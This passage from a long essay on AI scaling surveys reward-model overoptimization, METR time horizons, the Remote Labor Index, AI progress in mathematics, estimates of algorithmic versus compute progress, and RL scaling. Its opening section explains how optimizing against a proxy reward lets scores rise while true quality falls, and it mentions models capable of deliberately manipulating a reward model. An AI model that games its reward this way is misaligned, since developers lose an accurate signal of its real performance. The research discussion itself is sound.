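where α and β are fitted constants that depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at zero, the score of the original model, at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times further out. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

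| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress while the answers got worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the gold score for up to 60,000. The prediction was accurate, so the evidence for the formula is much like the evidence for the scaling laws for loss. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the language model could go further before the gold score fell. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a language model with 6 billion parameters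 as for one with 1.2 billion, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Picking answers with higher proxy scores then still raises the gold score on average, but half as fast as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length stops helping.

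Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, its top answer was a remark about tornadoes, which the gold model scored much lower. Among 30,000, its top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it above the sponge. Most people would rate the sponge higher, so the gold model is itself a proxy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. This gap is the main difficulty for goals with no agreed measure.

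*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same pattern in training methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

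Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more comparison data would help. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once data is the bottleneck, doubling the gain means quadrupling log M, which takes a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Any power law eventually grows faster than this.

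Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while the square root of M explained 80.3%. But plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for very slow growth than for this exact formula. They chose among answers that a fixed model had already written, and have not tested the formula on human judges or on a model in training.

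A developer can get better results by collecting new comparisons as the model changes. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds with fresh feedback in each would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k, if α and β stay the same across rounds. Fresh feedback helps only to the extent that the people giving it can recognise a better answer.

### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

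In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish the weak scaling hypothesis, that loss follows a power law in compute, from the strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They consider the weak hypothesis easy to test, since it would fail if loss stopped falling, but uninteresting by itself. Few people would care whether the power law held if lower loss had no connection with ability.

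They argue that nobody can currently test the strong hypothesis, because its supporters do not say which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model shows no new abilities, supporters can always expect them from the next one.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's other objection concerns measurement. Psychologists have reason to believe that their tests of whether an ape understands what others are thinking measure something real, because the tests correlate with one another and the ability would have helped apes to cooperate and compete. Nobody has a comparable account of what a language model's abilities are for. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin regard the IQ scores that journalists report for chatbots as effectively meaningless, because the models' results lack the correlations that make such tests informative about people.

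Their argument works against the vague form of the strong hypothesis, but a supporter can drop the claim of unpredictability. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores, for example, could have been wrong. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves recommend registering exact predictions in advance. Their point about correlation is also weaker now that Lewis reports that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but this correlation does not identify the ability behind the scores. A general claim about cognitive ability therefore remains untested, though claims about particular tasks can be tested one at a time.

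Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that an ability can exist without a measure of it, just as things were hot and cold before anyone had a thermometer. People can also judge a piece of work without a theory of intelligence.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out long tasks, on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The index is the share of projects on which people judge the agent's result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

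In 13 months, the success rate rose almost 17-fold, from 2.5% to 41.3%, while the failure rate fell by two fifths, from 97.5% to 58.7%. Both descriptions are correct but give very different impressions of the same progress, which is Lewis's complaint about vertical axes. Still, the index is an unusually close proxy for the goal, because clients want acceptable work and the index counts it. The rise therefore matters whatever it implies about intelligence in general.

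The index is strong evidence that AI can improve quickly at work that no formula can grade. But it covers only jobs that a client has already chosen and described. It does not test whether AI can decide which projects are worth doing, as a research director or a minister must.

### Tasks measured in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on each task, mostly in software, and record whether a model succeeds. They then fit a curve of this form:

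probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, b sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

In their original March 2025 study, METR's researchers tested whether the trend held for messier work. They scored the longer tasks on 16 features of real jobs, such as surroundings that change during the work or the lack of an easy way to check it. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. But no task scored above 8 out of 16, and the researchers thought writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Most tasks used to estimate the original horizons also took people eight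 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported a trend of about tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Forecasts could go out of date quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how in January she expected the longest horizon to grow from about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, to about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because few of the tasks were still hard enough to show the model's limits.

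Lewis notes that the step from five hours to 12 added more hours than all the progress before it. The same step was about one and a quarter doublings. Equal ratios may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

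The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number leaves the ratios between models, and therefore the doubling time, unchanged. But an error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. If METR's most skilled testers did the hardest tasks, for instance, its times for those tasks would be too short and the true growth faster than it appears.

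METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but judgement lags behind coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

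These results limit what one can infer from the 2025 study. AI systems improved on both tidy tasks and messy tasks with a recognisable result, such as a working program. They are further from doing well on tasks that consist mainly of judgement, and METR's results on those tasks do not yet establish a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly warns that the three measures on which it found a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically.

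### Mathematics, where computers can check the answer

Automatic checking supplies a reward that is harder for a model to exploit than a learned one. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. For a correctly stated theorem, the proxy and the gold score are the same, so more optimisation cannot make them diverge.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all.

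OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so most of the results were general proofs, which take more than a search for one exception. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so its success rate was about 9%, and few measures of research ability count successes and attempts so clearly.

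Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14. Errors in a research strategy or an economic policy can go unnoticed for years, and people may never agree that they were errors. Some judgement remains even in mathematics, because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement captures the problem mathematicians had in mind. Leech and colleagues note that people still have to compare the two.

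Mathematics also has no agreed measure of importance. djbinder's count gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as any other problem in the top 100. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs, and describes the result as a model-based assessment rather than an expert consensus. A count of solved problems alone can't measure how much mathematics has advanced, because that depends on which problems matter, and choosing those is a form of research judgement.

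### Trends and laws

The gains in freelance work, long tasks and mathematics are trends over time, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute, data or model size. Between October 2025 and November 2026, developers changed model size, data, later training and software tools all at once, so a developer cannot use the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% to predict how much ten times the compute would improve results.

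A trend can continue for years, but extending it means assuming that its unmeasured causes will continue too. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning's share of compute spending cannot keep multiplying once it is sizeable. Past horizons alone would not reveal that slowdown. Cotra's forecast was too low, although she had raised it above the long-run trend. Gao and colleagues' formulas passed a test on new data, but they apply to models too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating to models that could.

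Messy work could still follow a scaling law. To test this, a developer would fix a set of projects and a panel of judges, train models by the same recipe with several compute budgets, and record a forecast for a larger model before training it. The Remote Labor Index already provides suitable projects and a way of judging them. To run the same test on policy work, people would first have to agree on how to measure good policy.

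## How much progress came from compute, data and new methods

Developers have usually increased compute, improved their data and changed their methods at the same time, so the improvement from one model to the next does not show how much each contributed. Separating these contributions is the main test of the claim that progress follows scale.

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed result, such as a given loss. If the compute needed halves every eight months, it halves six times in four years, a 64-fold reduction. A loss that took 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP at the start then takes 10^20 FLOP at the end. A developer who still uses 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP gets a better model, which would have taken 64 times as much compute with the old methods.

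If the developer's compute also grows fourfold a year, it grows 256-fold in four years. Combined with the 64-fold gain from algorithms, that raises effective compute about 16,000-fold. Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare their logarithms. A factor of 256 is eight doublings and 64 is six, so compute accounts for 8 of the 14 doublings (57%) and algorithms for the other 6 (43%). "Algorithms" is a loose label, because the measure counts anything that saves compute, including better training text.

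### Estimates from image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained newer networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 set off the deep-learning boom. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. EfficientNet, from 2019, matched that score with 1/44 of AlexNet's compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same period.

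The figure of 44 depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and the figure would have been 30 if training had stopped there. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient.

Hernandez and Brown credited the 44-fold saving in compute to a handful of ideas, including residual connections and batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network as it trains. Choosing a sensible network size also helped. Shrinking a ResNet, a standard image network, to suit the easy target of matching AlexNet cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.1. They thought the 44-fold figure probably understated progress, because a saving can be measured only after some system has reached the result. The figure leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier systems,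 for example.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used the published results of many networks instead of retraining them. They fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year, and treated the improvement associated with the year as algorithmic. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of four to 25 months.

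Progress in methods looks faster when it is measured against a harder target. By one estimate, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every three weeks. This happens because an old design may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a high score, or may never reach it.

Erdil and Besiroglu divided the credit using Shapley values, which average each change's contribution over the possible orders of the changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old network gets 40% of images wrong. A new method alone would cut that to 30%, more compute alone to 28%, and both together to 20%. The method removes 10 points of error if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, an average of 9. Compute removes 12 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, an average of 11. The method therefore gets 45% of the credit and compute gets 55%.

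By this estimate, algorithms produced 25% to 70% of the improvement between pairs of well-known networks, and compute produced roughly 30% to 50%. Algorithms mattered more in the early years, accounting for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 but only 31% from ResNet-50 to BiT, where larger training sets also contributed.

### Estimates from language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their losses on Wikipedia articles and Penn Treebank. They took DeepMind's formula and let each parameter and token become more valuable every year:

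L = E + A / (N × e^(g × t))^α + B / (D × e^(h × t))^β

Here t is time in years, and g and h are the rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at rate g + h and doubles every ln 2 / (g + h) years. The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, so g + h is about 1 per year.

| Study | Evidence | Compute requirement halves every | 95% interval |
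|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Networks matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 16 months | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image networks since 2012 | 9 months | 4–25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 months |

Ho and colleagues calculated that better algorithms from 2014 to 2023 were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual compute grew about a millionfold, so it accounts for 58% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. In their Shapley analysis, larger models and datasets accounted for 60% to 95% of the progress. None of their data showed a compute saving even half as large as 22,000-fold. Observing one directly would have required training a 2014 design with a budget that nobody had at the time.

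Ho and colleagues also assumed that methods improved steadily over time and were the same across laboratories. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this could distort the result. If laboratories with better methods use less data because they need less, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates how fast methods improved. If those laboratories use more data, the errors are reversed. Whitfill suspected the first case, because Ho and colleagues' exponent for data was about 0.04, while experiments with a fixed method give about 0.37. Taken at face value, the difference means that they overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, which would turn a halving time of eight months into six years.

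Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the true error is probably smaller. The experimental figure comes from a formula that includes the irreducible loss. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula leaves it out, which makes exponents look smaller, though they report that adding it hardly changed their doubling time.

Estimates for newer models are higher and even less certain. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year for models from 2023 to 2025. This includes improvements in training after pretraining. Such estimates rely on a few models whose compute outsiders have to guess. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study with Besiroglu, gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after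 xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, the same performance would take 5^12, or about 244 million, times less compute.

His own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He finds even tenfold hard to explain by new algorithms alone. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its design would be a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look very different. He suggests that some methods save more compute at larger scales and that much of the gain comes from better data.

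### Methods that pay off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain one invention at a time. They replaced modern components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute each version needed. No single change halved the compute needed, and most saved much less. Multiplying the separate savings from four changes made since 2017 gives a factor of 3.55, but together the four reduced compute by a factor of only 1.33.

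The switch from LSTMs to transformers behaved differently. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute therefore grows as C^0.28, so it becomes about seven times as large when C increases a thousandfold. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one loss level and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. In 2021 Droppo and Elibol had also found that, in speech models, transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs.

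A transformer without the four later changes had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. Those changes therefore lowered the curve without making it much steeper.

DeepMind's correction to the balance between model size and data also became more valuable with scale. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues took as typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated these savings:

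| Change | Compute saved | Share of the gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| OpenAI's balance to DeepMind's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and smaller changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

Mixture-of-experts models, like the Switch Transformer, use only some of their parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took an estimate of a twofold compute saving from other studies and treated it as constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies, one estimating a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP and the other a twentyfold saving at 10^20. These estimates disagree, but the saving grew with compute in both studies, so mixture-of-experts may be a third method whose value depends on scale.

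At 10^16 FLOP, all the changes together would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 20. The rest of the 3,360-fold gain came from using the same inventions in larger runs, so it depends on scale as much as on method. Measured progress can therefore continue without new inventions. In Gundlach and colleagues' projection, the advantage of mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs grows by 63% a year as budgets increase, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

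The total of 3,360 is very uncertain, because it is extrapolated from runs below 10^18 FLOP. With the loss at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value, making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller lowers the total to 485, and making it 25% larger raises it to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which probably favoured the LSTM, since transformers do better mainly on the later tokens of long passages. In their sensitivity tests, the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain.

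### Better data or better models

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters credit to algorithms comes from better data, though he presented no detailed evidence. Patel and Han tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text, then trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP.

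The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model with newer versions of most components. The training text ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on far more of the web and uses a classifier to pick the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han could not compare the models by loss because their training text differed. Instead, they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

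At the largest compute budget, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined saving. The two effects were mostly independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44 in six years, which means it halved every 13 months. This is slower than the 8.4-month halving time that Ho and colleagues reported. The difference is expected if some methods save more compute at larger scales, although the two studies used different tests.

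Patel and Han's experiment has several limits:

- **The runs were small.** GPT-4 used about two million times as much compute. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to repeat it more often. Forethought cites a paper, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, that found it best not to filter at all when compute is plentiful.
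- **Benchmark scores are a noisy measure.** Patel and Han repeated runs with different random numbers to reduce the noise. Repetition would not correct for filters that happen to favour text resembling exam questions, which would make the data look better than it is for other purposes.
- **The comparison starts with GPT-2.** GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the experiment leaves out what Gundlach and colleagues consider the most valuable change of method.
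- **Every recipe worked at this scale.** Patel and Han think the main value of many model improvements was to make much larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and saving memory. A small experiment gives them no credit for that.

Other evidence suggests that data quality still matters in much larger runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports scores from Nvidia for models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model trained on Nvidia's own collection averaged 60.1 across ten tasks, against 57.0 and 53.2 for two other modern collections. The gap of nearly seven points between the best and worst collections was larger than the gain from the paper's new architecture. But it is a difference in scores, so it cannot confirm a twelvefold saving in compute.

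Some of the gain from data also comes from compute that someone else has already used. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called its teacher. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Researchers who count only the smaller model's training see a thirtyfold reduction in compute, but they leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Brooks made a similar objection to Sutton's bitter lesson.

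### A test that AI companies could run

AI companies could separate the effects of scale and method far better than outsiders can, because they know how much compute they used and can retrain their own models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses how they measure progress now and proposes a correction. In his hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and newer algorithms in 2026. On the scaling curve for the 2025 algorithms, matching the newer model would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new algorithms seem to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3.

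Part of that saving may exist only because the 2026 run was larger. To find out, the company would train another model with the 2026 algorithms and the 2025 budget. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the new ones reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 at the old scale.

In this example, effective compute grew tenfold. The larger budget contributed a factor of 3 and the algorithms a factor of 2.5. The remaining factor of 1.33 appears only when the company has both, and there is no objective way to assign it to either.

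Davidson thinks this shared factor is small when companies compare each model with one from a few months or a year earlier, because compute has had little time to grow. It is much larger in a comparison of LSTMs with the transformers of 2023, which spans many years of compute growth. He wants to know whether AI systems that improve their own algorithms could speed up progress without more hardware, and he asks companies to publish these measurements. If they also trained old and new models on both old and new data, as Patel and Han did, they could separate the effects of data and algorithms.

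### Dividing the credit

The table below shows the share of growth in effective compute that is due to actual compute under each estimate, on a logarithmic scale. The first two rows use the millionfold growth in compute from 2014 to 2023. The others assume compute grows fivefold a year, the rate the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the largest models.

| Estimate | More compute | Everything else | What the rest includes |
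|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 58% | 42% | Data and methods together |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 63% | 37% | Transformer 27%, DeepMind's balance 6%, other methods 4% |
| Patel and Han | 72% | 28% | Data 18%, model recipes 10% |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 41% | 59% | Data, methods and later training |

These shares are rough. The third row assumes that savings measured in small runs carry over to the largest models. In the second row, compute's share depends on who gets credit for the savings that appear only above 10^16 FLOP. It is 63% if the credit goes to the transformer's inventors and 86% if it all goes to compute, and the measurements are consistent with either choice.

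Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) make the strongest recent case for scale in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They analysed the scores of 809 models, released between late 2022 and early 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They estimated how much of each score came from compute, from progress shared by all developers, and from advantages particular to one company. Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Between the best early model in their data and the best late one, compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared progress was worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

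The 5,000-fold growth overstates the importance of compute because it is measured from Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 came out in the same early period and used far more compute. If the largest compute budgets instead grew fivefold a year, they grew 25-fold in two years. With shared progress of 7.5 times, compute's share would be about 60%, close to the first two rows of the table.

Mertens and colleagues found that methods and data mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell by a factor of 50. Even after the researchers adjusted for developer and release date, the most efficient tenth of models used compute at least 41 times as effectively as the least efficient tenth. A company with a small budget can therefore gain a lot from better methods and data, though not enough to catch up with the largest models.

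Compute accounts for the largest share of progress in most of these estimates, but a lot is left unexplained. Better data probably accounts for much of the remainder since 2019, and a few lasting methods for most of the remainder before that. The transformer is by far the most important of these methods. They also account for some of the growth in compute, because developers would have had less reason to pay for huge training runs if models had stopped improving or training had kept breaking down.

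The many other published methods account for almost no measurable share of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues tested four later changes to the transformer that stayed in use, and together these reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. Methods that failed the fair comparisons of 2017 to 2021 presumably added less. Estimates based on the models people trained miss some of the value of this research, because they don't count what researchers learned from ideas that didn't work. They also cannot show whether an abandoned method, like the GAN, would have worked well at scales nobody tried.

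## The reported stall of 2024 and the loss curves of 2026

Most of these estimates are based on models released before mid-2025. By then, journalists and some prominent researchers were saying that larger pretraining runs no longer produced worthwhile gains.

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's expectations. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". In a talk that December he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing while there is only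 one internet to train on. A year later he told Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Sutton, that the age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an age of research.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put its pretraining compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's. Developers paid 30 times as much per input token as they did for GPT-4o, and many could not tell what they gained for the higher price. OpenAI withdrew the model from its API within five months.

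Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had already made a forecast that went further than these reports. In 2024 they argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that there was "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They thought developers might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none. In their view, good training text was running short, customers wanted cheaper models, and building bigger ones did not look like good business. They compared the situation to the speed of aircraft, which rose with no sign of slowing until the 1970s, then stopped rising mainly because airlines preferred to save fuel.

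Marcus had been predicting since 2022 that larger language models would keep having trouble with facts, reasoning and unfamiliar cases, and would never be reliable enough. In December 2025, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he said the field was coming to agree with him. He cited the mood at that year's NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, and a study in which 95% of companies saw little return on generative AI. The study is weak evidence about scaling, since a company can fail to profit from a model that is improving.

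### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

While pretraining seemed to be stalling, AI companies found other uses for compute. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. To train such a model, developers give a pretrained model problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of the steps in the attempts that succeed. Over many rounds, the model learns to write long chains of reasoning before answering, trying an approach, checking it and starting again if it fails.

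A developer can then use compute for more reinforcement learning (RL) or for letting the model think longer about each question. OpenAI published a chart for each, and both show the straight line on a logarithmic axis that Ord describes for a school mathematics competition. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so readers could not tell how much compute was used.

A score cannot rise in a straight line forever, because it stops at 100% or earlier. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues at Meta and several universities fitted a more realistic curve in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025):

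pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the pass rate before it starts, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. With invented constants of R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and M = 10,000 hours of processor time, the pass rate is 24% after 1,000 hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and 60% after a million. The middle of this S-shaped curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, so a chart like OpenAI's could show that part of the curve.

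Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 processor hours to compare recipes. They fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor hours, and it predicted the second half well. Many popular tricks changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling but not the ceiling itself. A few raised the ceiling, such as calculating the network's last layer with more precise numbers, which moved it from about 52% to 61%. Some recipes that led when compute was small had lower ceilings and fell behind when it was large, just as the classifiers of Cortes and colleagues changed places when the training set grew. Researchers can use the curve to find this out before doing the full run.

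In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated how much compute this kind of scaling takes. He measured the slopes of OpenAI's two charts and found that the one for RL was about half as steep as the one for thinking. Raising the competition score from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much thinking, but would take about 10,000 times as much RL. Earlier studies had found that 1,000 times as much thinking gives about the same gain as 100 times as much pretraining, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking, Ord concluded that an equal gain from RL alone would take about a million times the compute.

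RL learns so slowly partly because each attempt yields little information. In pretraining, the model gets a training signal from every token, whereas in RL it may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit. If it succeeds 1% of the time, an average attempt yields 0.08 bits.

The first increases in RL still added little to total compute. If a company uses 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on RL, a tenfold increase in RL adds 9 units, or 9% of the total. If it already uses 100 units on RL, the same increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. Ord inferred that the easy gains were nearly over by late 2025. His figure of a million comes from a single competition and charts without numbers, so it could be wrong by a large factor, but the arithmetic above does not depend on it.

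### Scale or a new method

The table gives loss and test scores for several OpenAI models of this period. The figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of data that Anthropic published in December 2026. The scores are from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which differs slightly from Epoch's original (o3 scores 149 instead of 147).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
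|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

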